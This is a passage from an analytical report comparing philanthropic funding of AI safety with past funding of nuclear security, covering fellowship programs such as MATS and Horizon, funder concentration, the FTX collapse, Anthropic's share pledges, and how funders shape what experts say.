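| BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses | More than 4,500 people trained | One passage counts them as enrolled, another as trained |

The first three are real achievements, because people who don't depend on Coefficient Giving chose to use the work. Evaluators would still call them outputs, since nobody has shown that any of them prevented an accident. Cybench also no longer shows much about how dangerous the newest models are, because they solve nearly all of its tasks. The training figures are weaker evidence because there is no comparison with the people the programs turned away.

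The list includes no laws. The nearest candidate is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their largest models and take precautions against catastrophes. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored the bill. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Many other groups worked on both bills, so a grant to one of them accounts for little of the result.

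No outside evaluation of the whole program, like the one ORS Impact made of MacArthur's nuclear grants, seems to be public. Coefficient Giving, which spends $1 billion a year, could easily pay for one.

### Money for the developers

Some critics say that donors who feared advanced AI helped build the companies that develop it. The best evidence is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversaw its safety and governance work. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership and only a little from the money. It also argued that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on risk.

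Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the grant's main benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety organization. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That fits the known sums, since the Berkeley center and the 2015 competition together had cost less than $7 million. But OpenAI had asked only for safety research funding, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have sought an endorsement on this scale.

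OpenAI could probably have managed without the grant. One participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls that Sam Altman, a leader of OpenAI, treated the seat as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to refuse. OpenAI's probable independence from the grant weakens the charge that philanthropy created it. It also weakens Open Philanthropy's case for the grant, because an organization that doesn't need a donor's money has little reason to take the donor's advice. A commenter also points out that it is hard to establish what difference any one board member makes.

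Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, by then at CSET, joined that year. The clearest test of the board's power came in November 2023, when she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The directors' seats gave them much less power than Altman had through the loyalty of employees and investors.

The connection to Anthropic is closer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part. They invested rather than making grants, but early money matters more to a new company than $30 million did to OpenAI, so critics have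 a stronger case here.

Defenders reply that Google and others would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it is better if some developers take the dangers seriously. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 before it became law gives this argument some support. Critics answer that another strong competitor makes all developers hurry. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has a good way to measure which is larger.

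The grants also helped staff the companies. Coefficient Giving counts it as a success that MATS alumni work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These alumni may make the companies more careful, but safety research can also improve the companies' products. In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano (who also advised Open Philanthropy) and several colleagues showed how to train an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. They meant the method partly as a step toward safer systems, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell. Other researchers would probably have found the method within a few years, though perhaps not before the race among developers began.

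Coefficient Giving now pays to move people from AI companies into safety work. In 2026 it started Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new safety organizations, and it thinks many of the best candidates work at the leading AI companies.

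## Fellowships in nuclear security and in AI

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind recruits people already established at AI companies. Many other newcomers to AI safety and governance enter through fellowships of three months to a year. Foundations also recruited nuclear experts through fellowships, but they took far fewer people and usually gave each of them more time.

### The nuclear programs

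In 1985 the Social Science Research Council, a New York nonprofit, began running fellowships in peace and security with MacArthur's money. They lasted two years and went to doctoral students and recent PhDs, who could work at almost any suitable university or institute. Fellows had to spend part of their time training outside their own discipline, so a political scientist might learn how missiles work and a physicist might study Soviet politics. This slowed the fellowship, but it was useful because people who understood the weapons often knew little about the governments that owned them.

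The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship started in 1987. Twice a year it selects a handful of recent college graduates and pays them to work for six to nine months at a Washington group such as the Arms Control Association. The Stanton Foundation's Nuclear Security Fellows program, which dates from about 2010, typically pays scholars for a year of research at a place such as Harvard, MIT, Stanford or the RAND Corporation, and each host picks its own fellows. Both programs were small even compared with Harvard's arms control center, which averaged about 16 research fellows a year.

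The MacArthur Foundation's grants to Stanford are the best guide to what a nuclear security fellow cost. In 2014 it gave Stanford $2.37 million to support four to six fellows a year for four years, along with a senior mentor and training in how to talk to the press. That comes to $99,000 to $148,000 per fellow per year, or roughly $140,000 to $200,000 in today's money. The next grant, in 2018, was a third smaller and paid for up to four fellows a year.

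MacArthur wanted these fellows to "lead the future formulation of nuclear policy", and it would take decades to check whether they did. No public study seems to compare the fellows of any nuclear fellowship program with the people it turned down.

### The AI programs

MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest. On the main technical track, research skills counted for half the score. Mentors then ranked the people who had applied to work with them.

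According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows that summer received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals, and about three-quarters of MATS fellows go on to an extension. For winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $19,200 and doubled the computing budget to $24,000. Ryan Kidd of MATS, raising money for the 2026 programs, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The new stipend and computing budget total $43,200 before housing, so a place now probably costs a good deal more than Kidd's figure.

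The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know AI or biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks. Its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) says it trained 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort. That is almost twice as many people as MacArthur placed in Congress during its whole nuclear bet. Another advertisement, *Program Director, Talent*, reports well over 1,000 applications for a single round, so Horizon is probably even more selective than MATS. Applicants don't need policy experience, and fellows spend about three months learning part-time how the federal government works.

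Horizon pays well by the standards of Washington nonprofits. The base salary for its 2027 fellows is $78,000 for the most junior, $130,000 for most others and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). With allowances for benefits, training and moving, a $130,000 fellow costs up to $153,000 a year, not counting Horizon's staff.

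The research center GovAI runs three-month summer fellowships in London and Washington. In 2026, the London fellowship paid £12,000 plus travel and had no strict degree requirements, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

AI developers also run programs. Anthropic pays outside researchers to do about four months of safety research supervised by its staff. OpenAI's six-month residency brings people from other fields into its research teams, where safety is one of several subjects they may work on. Both companies also use these programs to assess potential hires.

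| Program | Who it takes | Length | Where fellows work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRC-MacArthur | Doctoral students, recent PhDs | 2 years | Universities and institutes | MacArthur |
| Scoville | Recent graduates | 6–9 months | Washington peace and security groups | Foundations and individuals |
| Stanton | Doctoral students to junior faculty | Usually 1 year | University centers, think tanks | Stanton Foundation |
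| MATS | Researchers, including students | 12 weeks, often extended | With mentors from developers, nonprofits and government | Mainly Coefficient Giving |
| Horizon | Technical experts at any career stage | 6–12 months, renewable | Congress, agencies, think tanks | Good Ventures and unnamed donors |
| GovAI summer | Researchers, with or without degrees | 3 months | GovAI's offices | Coefficient Giving and others |
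| Anthropic | Technical researchers | About 4 months | With Anthropic's staff | Anthropic |

Horizon's donors are harder to identify than the table suggests. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, but three charities that pass on their clients' money gave $17.4 million between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Critics have questioned whose views Horizon's fellows bring to Congress, and anonymous donations make it harder for Horizon to answer them.

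A MATS place would cost about $177,000 over a full year, so AI fellows cost about as much per year as Stanford's nuclear fellows did. AI programs train more people because donors have more money and most of the programs are short. A MATS fellow finishes a project on the mentor's subject, while the SSRC fellows had two years and were required to learn a second subject. Short training makes sense if advanced AI is a few years away, but it may produce people who know one research agenda and little else.

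### What a placement rate counts

Horizon reported in January 2026 that all of its fellows had found placements. This is unsurprising because Horizon pays their salaries. A Senate committee that accepts a fellow gets a full-time specialist for free. A more useful figure is that over 90 percent of alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

MATS reports that 75 percent of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd's figure for those who finished before 2025 was 80 percent. The newer figure may be lower because the newest alumni have had less time to find jobs.

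MATS also surveys its alumni. In 2024, 46 percent answered, and 78 percent of those were working on alignment, according to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. The true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them did. A 2025 survey drew 123 replies, and MATS warned that the people who reply tend to be the successful ones.

That survey also asked what had helped. The most common answer was better research skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), the contacts they had made (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). An employer who hires someone for a skill they learned at MATS gains a better researcher, but a fellow hired because of a stronger résumé may simply have beaten an equally good applicant.

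In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked what 17 AI programs, including MATS, Horizon and Anthropic's, publish about their results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programs. She accepts that small organizations in a hurry have reasons to skip this work, but donors have put at least $70 million into such programs.

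The programs' figures also cannot be added together, because two programs may count the same person as a success. About a fifth of the alumni of nine AI fellowships had done more than one.

### A hundred fellows

Suppose a program trains 100 fellows at $40,800 each, and 80 of them later work in the field, a placement rate of 80 percent. The program costs about $4.1 million, or $51,000 for each fellow who works in the field. If 50 of those 80 would have entered the field without the program, it added 30 people, at $136,000 each. If 75 would have entered anyway, it added only five, at $816,000 each. The placement rate is 80 percent in both cases, so a donor can't use it to tell them apart.

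Many fellows might have entered the field even without a fellowship. Programs choose applicants who are already committed, and more selective programs are likely to admit more committed people. Thomas-Walters cites MATS's finding that 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24 percent of that cohort's fellows said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor.

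Two programs have tried to estimate how many people they brought into the field. One of them, BlueDot Impact, traced 342 people who had taken one of its early courses and found 123 working more or less full-time on AI safety. Of these, 18 were already doing so before the course, 85 had hoped to, and 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. If the course made the difference only for those 20, it brought about 6 percent of the 342 into the field. The share could be higher, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

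The other is AI Safety Camp, a low-budget program in which volunteers work on research projects. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside assessment by Holton and Yagudin that the camp paid for, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. Yagudin is an alumnus of the camp, so the assessment wasn't fully independent. But the camp published the estimate even though it makes the program look much less successful than a placement rate would.

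A program could better estimate its effect by also tracking the applicants it nearly accepted, because selection is fairly arbitrary near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues and later rated them again. His ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and he had first rated one of the two who turned out strongest "below average". If 80 percent of the applicants just above the cutoff and 50 percent of those just below it were working in the field 18 months later, the program probably caused much of the difference. Researchers could find most of these job histories on LinkedIn, though programs would need a legal basis for using old applications.

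Few programs are large enough to make this comparison alone, and it would be awkward at MATS, where about 100 mentors each rank their own applicants and there is no single cutoff. MATS keeps a waitlist, which would be a natural place to start. Some rejected applicants join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond existing programs, not its effect compared with no fellowship.

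Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. In the example, if the 50 people who would have entered the field anyway start six months early, the program gains 25 years of work. The 30 added people would do that much in ten months. But if the program really added only five people, they would need five years to do as much, and Kidd would be right to stress speed.

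He also objected to choosing fellows by lottery, because a weaker cohort would be too great a loss when advanced AI may be only a few years away. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to people on an old waitlist. He says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it hasn't published the results.

The example also assumes that a new person fills a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone worse. Thomas-Walters's audit found no program that had published anything on this. She cites a review by Weronika Żurek that suggests the field has a greater shortage of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers than of junior researchers. If so, some of the 30 people took jobs that others would have done equally well.

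### Where the fellows go

Nuclear fellows mostly went to universities, think tanks and government, partly because few companies needed specialists in missile treaties. Horizon's alumni follow the same pattern, with jobs at the State Department and the Department of War. GovAI's alumni have gone to a wider mix of employers. GovAI says those who moved on in 2025 went to the US Senate, Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, among other places.

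Technical fellows are much closer to the developers. MATS's mentors for the winter of 2027 include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some fellows will spend their 12 weeks working for a possible employer. MATS's 75 percent figure doesn't separate alumni at these companies from those at nonprofits. In an informal tally of more than 600 alumni of AI fellowships, about 30, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading developers outside the safety teams. So the programs don't seem to be sending many people to make AI more powerful, but the tally was quick and left out everyone on a safety team.

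The closest nuclear equivalent to a fellowship that places people at AI developers would be one that trained physicists to work on warhead safety at Livermore. That work is useful, and someone inside a developer can fix a model before its release, which an outsider can't. But such a fellowship wouldn't have produced an outside critic like Frank von Hippel. Donors who want independent experts should count fellows who join developers separately from those who work outside them.

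### Who leaves first

A few grantees told the MacArthur Foundation's evaluators that women and people of color who had recently joined the nuclear field were the first to leave when money was short. Nobody seems to have counted the departures, but the claim is plausible because newcomers tend to hold the short-term posts that disappear when a grant ends.

AI safety could have the same problem on a larger scale. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field in 2025. Some are repeat fellows, and the field is growing fast, but it is unlikely to have jobs for all of them even while funding is plentiful. If funding shrinks, the newest people will probably be the first to leave, as reportedly happened in the nuclear field. Those with technical training will be able to find work at AI companies, but donors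 who wanted independent experts will be less satisfied with that outcome.

Donors could set aside some fellowship money to pay for fellows' next jobs. Paying a junior researcher $150,000 a year for two years costs as much as seven MATS places, so this is a hard choice for a program that reports how many people it has trained.

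## How much each field depends on its largest funder

How badly newcomers suffer when a funder leaves depends partly on whether anyone else can replace the money. Two numbers help to measure this. One is the largest funder's share of all giving in the field. The other is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of every funder's squared share, so it is 1 if one funder supplies everything and 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if four funders supply a quarter each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. In their 2023 guidelines, American antitrust officials called a market "highly concentrated" if its index was above 0.18.

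### The AI safety funders

The table uses informal estimates from mid-2026 of what private grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Grantmaker | What it is | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | 35 | 30 |
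| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science funder | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | 10 | no forecast |
| Manifund | Open platform for regranters | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals | 3 | no forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns 26 percent of OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
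| Lightcone Commons | New fund backed by Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training group that began making grants in 2026 | 0 | 4 |

Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million of the field's $554 million in 2025, or 72 percent. The concentration index was about 0.54, equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size. If the 2026 forecasts are right, Coefficient's share will fall to 56 percent of $1.78 billion, and the index will fall to about 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal funders.

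Most of that improvement depends on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, and the forecasts of their giving are weak. The Longview forecast extrapolates from the growth in its reported total in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation forecast is a guess based on $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion to all its causes. If each gave half the forecast amount, Coefficient's share would be 68 percent and the index would be 0.48.

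The 2025 figures have problems too. Coefficient's own total for AI that year was $351 million, which would make its share 70 percent and the index 0.51, but it also makes some grants it doesn't publish. A small amount is counted twice because some of these grantmakers fund one another. The estimates also leave out governments and AI companies. If those had given outside researchers another $150 million in 2025, Coefficient's share would have been 57 percent. But that money wouldn't help a group campaigning for stricter AI laws, since governments rarely fund such work and the laws would bind the companies.

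### Nuclear security and climate

Nobody seems to have published a concentration index for the nuclear security field, but it must fall between the square of the largest funder's share and the share itself. Toma put private nuclear giving at about $47 million a year and MacArthur's part at $15 million, or 32 percent, so the index was between 0.10 and 0.32 before MacArthur left. If MacArthur's share was 45 percent, as the foundation itself reportedly estimated, the range is 0.20 to 0.45. Either way, the nuclear field was less concentrated than AI safety was in 2025. Anyone with access to the grant records Toma used could calculate the exact figure.

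The other nuclear funders would have had to give about 1.5 times as much as they did to replace MacArthur's funding, while the other funders on the AI list would have had to give 3.6 times as much to replace Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding.

Climate data are worse, because the published totals generally don't show what each funder gave. The largest single pledge is probably the $10 billion that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos promised in 2020 to spend by 2030. Spread evenly, that is $1 billion a year, or 7 to 11 percent of the $9 billion to $15 billion that donors gave in 2023. If nobody gives more than Bezos, the index is at most 0.11. The field used to be much more concentrated. In 2008 three foundations committed more than $1.1 billion to ClimateWorks, about five times what the 28 foundations in the 2007 survey were spending on climate each year.

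### When a small funder leaves

Some organizations can depend on a funder much more heavily than its share of the whole field's funding suggests. Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative spent $24.7 million on 128 grants from 2008 to 2014, or about $3.5 million a year, which was probably less than a tenth of private nuclear giving. Over half the money went to five organizations, including the Carnegie Endowment, the Ploughshares Fund and Stanford.

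Hewlett commissioned ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) to find out where the program had made a difference. The evaluators interviewed 35 people, 15 of them grantees, and read 720 grant reports. They credited Hewlett with shifting money from research toward advocacy and paying Ploughshares to coordinate the campaign for New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. They also credited it with helping to create a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors and making core grants, which few other nuclear funders offered.

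Program officers judged that more than 80 percent of the grants had met their targets. But the evaluators doubted that grantees' reports were always candid, since grantees who admitted failure could lose their next grant.

Hewlett had always meant the program to be temporary but hadn't set an end date. Other funders called its exit abrupt and opaque, and said they felt "blindsided" after years of planning together. Although Hewlett provided only a small share of the field's total funding, it had been the main funder of work in Brazil and Turkey, where the field had been tiny or nonexistent. The evaluators couldn't say who would continue that work.

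Toma describes a related problem at single organizations, where a funder can keep a grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years by being its only source of money without giving it enough to do its work well. Such a grantee barely affects the field's index, but it depends completely on that funder.

### The FTX collapse

MacArthur gave its grantees about three years' notice, while the FTX Future Fund gave almost none. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. On November 10, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX went bankrupt the next day.

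Some grantees also had to worry about money they had already received, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return what an insolvent company gave away. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety nonprofit, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, which ran several charities linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good), agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

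Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding. It could do this because it was the larger funder. No funder on the 2025 list could do the same for Coefficient's grantees.

### Anthropic's shares

The largest new source of money for AI safety may be the AI industry itself. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at that price, according to an Associated Press article carried by KSL. The holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* give a similar figure, since 80 percent of the founders' roughly 1.7 billion shares comes to $113 billion.

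Anthropic has also set aside 5 percent of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of stock. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates of the staff pledges and the match, which appear to be based on a share price of about $95. The table recalculates them at $83.

| Source | Value at $83 a share ($ billion) | How firm it is |
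|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 112 | A promise about shares the founders still own |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it owns |
| Staff pledges | 20 | Depends on employees keeping them |
| Company match | 46 | Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares, but the amount depends on staff giving |

The total is about 140 times what the AI safety funders expected to give in 2026, but only part of it will go to AI safety. Anthropic gave AI's effect on jobs as its example of a problem the Public Benefit Fund might take on, and the company had committed $200 million to that problem before it created the fund. One founder plans to give to a children's savings program, and many employees are expected to favor global health or animal welfare.

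The company match is probably the firmest promise, because Anthropic disclosed it to investors as an obligation. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each share that newer employees donate. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

The Public Benefit Fund's commitments are less binding than they look. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a limited liability company rather than a charity, so that it can choose between different forms of giving. It therefore doesn't have to pay out five percent a year or publish a list of its grants, as a private foundation must. Anthropic promises that the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or politics. The company may add another 2 percent of its shares each time its value rises 50 percent,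 but only if the board agrees.

Employees will also have to wait. They could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes by mid-May 2027 at the latest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Most employees can't give away the bulk of their shares before the spring either, so a charity can't protect itself by taking the stock now and selling it.

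### Gifts that fall with the share price

Ted Turner's shares collapsed after he made his pledge to NTI, and seven years after the pledge he had paid only 28 percent of it. An 80 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of its founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. That would still be an enormous sum, but a group that had hired staff based on the higher figure would struggle to pay them.

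Several AI safety funders would lose money at once if AI stocks crashed. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, although Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their shares into a nonprofit so as not to profit personally. The Herfindahl index doesn't reflect this shared exposure, so it understates the danger of a crash.

They also share a political risk. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticized effective altruism, which has ties to Anthropic's founders and many of the field's donors.

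### Donors who own the regulated company

These donors would also lose money if governments restricted AI. A law that lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth would cut the founders' planned giving by about $11 billion, roughly eleven times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. Even a founder who wanted none of the money for themselves could oppose the law for the sake of the charities.

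Anthropic's founders also run the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a single special share gives the seven of them 50.1 percent of the vote on key matters. A separate trust, meant to have independent trustees, elects most of the board, but the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In his reading, Anthropic also warns in the filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI, and refuses to slow down unless the whole industry does. A group that wanted Anthropic to slow down alone would be asking its own donors to give up something they have told investors is essential.

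The conflict is probably weaker for proposals that bind every developer, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The founders have promised to give away most of their shares, which few owners of coal or oil companies did. But each would still keep shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

### One large funder or several

The strongest practical argument for concentrating funding is that good grantmakers are scarce. A new foundation would have to learn the field or hire people away from Coefficient Giving, which has about 70 staff working on AI. A single large funder can also see which organizations the field lacks, while several funders may pay for the same project twice.

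Having more funders also gives a bad project more chances to find money. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, a project that five funders judge independently has a 41 percent chance of getting money, because only one of them has to make the mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it matters in AI safety, where some research can also help developers build more dangerous systems.

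By the same arithmetic, good projects are more likely to get funded when there are several funders. If each funder independently has a 30 percent chance of wrongly turning down a good project, the chance that all of them do is under 3 percent with three funders and about 0.2 percent with five. Having several funders is therefore better unless harmful projects do far more damage than good ones do good. Funders can also warn one another about harmful projects. A dominant funder has no equal to warn it, and the field's most criticized grant, the $30 million to OpenAI, came from the field's dominant funder.

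One organization may also be unable to spend the new money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so it would take more than five years to reach that level even if it doubled its giving every year. Large funders also tend to be poor judges of very small grants, where a quick answer matters more than a long investigation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, has said that there is "a great deal of room for other organizations" and that he doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

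The new donors' choices could change how concentrated the field's funding is. Suppose the founders paid out 5 percent of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that, about $560 million, went to AI safety. If all of it went through Coefficient Giving, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would rise to 67 percent and the index to 0.48. If the seven founders instead set up separate foundations of equal size, Coefficient's share would fall to 43 percent and the index to 0.23.

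Seven foundations that hired the same advisers would be less independent than the index implies. Betsy Taylor made a similar complaint about climate funders in 2009. The seven would also all hold Anthropic shares, so the field would need some donors whose money came from another industry to protect it from a crash in AI stocks.

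## Whether funders shape what experts say

New foundations would make AI funding less concentrated, but they wouldn't broaden the field's opinions if their founders all agreed. Scholars have long complained that the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations influenced what experts said, and since 2023 journalists and politicians have made a similar complaint about AI policy funders. The usual evidence is a list of grants, which shows who paid whom but not whether the money changed anyone's work.

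A funder can influence experts by choosing which people and questions to fund, or by attaching conditions to a grant. Grantees may also censor themselves for fear of losing the next grant.

### Foundations and American power

Inderjeet Parmar, then a professor of government at the University of Manchester, makes the broadest version of the complaint in *Foundations of the American Century* (2012). After 15 years of research, he concluded that Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller had helped build American dominance through networks of scholars, officials and institutions. The foundations claimed to be neutral but had connections in the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council, according to *Foundations were major force behind US rise as a superpower* (2012), a news release about the book. NetGalley's *Foundations of the American Century* lists his case studies as Nigeria, Chile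 and Indonesia. In *Inderjeet Parmar on Foundations and the American Century, Part 2*, Parmar says the influence continued after the Cold War. He credits foundation networks with promoting the theory that democracies don't fight one another, which he calls the central rationale of American security strategy since the Soviet collapse.

A Times Higher Education review of Parmar's *Foundations of the American Century* (2012) praised his archival work but objected to his "easy jump" from the networks to a deliberate plan for American dominance. The foundations may have spread these values because they thought people would benefit from them. *Conspiracy Philanthropy*, published by Philanthropy Roundtable, is more hostile, unsurprisingly, since the Roundtable is an association of donors.

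Motives matter less than either side suggests, though the objection about them is fair. McGeorge Bundy would have funded the same centers even if he sincerely believed that arms control was good for everyone. Parmar's critics can make a stronger argument by pointing to grants that went to dissenters. Ford funded Cornell researchers who opposed the Vietnam War, which Bundy had helped to expand, and MacArthur funded Daniel Ellsberg.

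Many of these dissenters still worked within limits that suited officials. In the 1970s arms control was a conservative alternative to disarmament, and the treaties it produced let both superpowers keep adding weapons. A funder can therefore support sharp disagreement about how to manage nuclear weapons while giving little to people who want to abolish them.

### Forty-five think tanks

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, of Sciences Po in Paris, studied whether money helps explain these limits. They examined 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security, and interviewed analysts and the managers who award grants. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* summarizes the results. All 45 think tanks acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Donors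 who favor abolition gave very little by comparison.

The interviews pointed to three kinds of influence:

- **Censorship** was rare. One analyst's whole project ended after a major funder intervened. Another interviewee said that his think tank went bankrupt when a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons withdrew its money, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023).
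- **Self-censorship** was common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders.
- **Filtering** mattered most, in the researchers' view. Funders decide which institutes and subjects get money, so people who already agree with them are more likely to have jobs.

A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems said they were "not that interested in the research". The company wanted to improve its brand and make grantees think twice before harming its interests.

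In the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), the transcript of a panel discussion, Pelopidas argues that money may have filtered which analysts think tanks hired. He accepts the common defense that these analysts believe what they write, but says their sincerity doesn't show that money had no effect.

The study couldn't compare think tanks with and without money from interested donors, because all 45 took such money. Think tanks might also recommend small changes to nuclear policy because officials won't listen to proposals for larger ones. Most don't publish exactly how much they receive from donors, so the researchers couldn't test whether those that took more money were more cautious. The admissions of self-censorship are stronger evidence, because analysts have little reason to invent something that embarrasses them.

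In the journal article, the researchers advise the public to regard institutions that take large sums from interested donors as "communications or public relations operations". But in their summary, they say they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and that they worry mainly about the makeup of the whole field. The summary's conclusion fits their evidence better.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons had reached a similar result with a smaller sample. Responsible Statecraft's *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* (2021) reports that almost all of the 12 major think tanks it examined took money in 2020 from companies involved in nuclear weapons. In a version that World BEYOND War reprinted under the same title, the campaigners admitted that they didn't know how the money had influenced the think tanks' work.

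### Conditions, questions and people

Direct conditions on a grant are the easiest kind of influence to recognize, though few become public. The Smith Richardson Foundation, a conservative funder, paid for a Cornell political scientist's 2002 book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, and its program officer asked him not to acknowledge the support. He later disclosed it. The foundation's tax form would have listed the grant, but readers of the book would have had no reason to look for it.

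The best-documented case of a funder choosing the question dates from 2015. Judith Reppy, who had found Cornell's neglected promise to Ford, and her colleague Catherine Kelleher had run a project on eliminating nuclear weapons. Carnegie paid for its first stage, which produced a course in Italy and a book. When they asked MacArthur for money to continue, its staff told them to change the subject from disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers", which became the subject of their final report in 2017.

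MacArthur was then preparing its bet on weapons material, and any foundation with a strategy turns down proposals that don't fit it. The new question was also useful to abolitionists, because countries would have to pass through small arsenals before reaching zero. But the change meant one less study of abolition, and it happened without censorship. MacArthur changed its mind a few years later, when some of its final grants paid for challenges to deterrence theory. It chose Harvard's Managing the Atom project to run a research network on the subject. The project had already received about $20 million from MacArthur, mainly for work that accepted deterrence.

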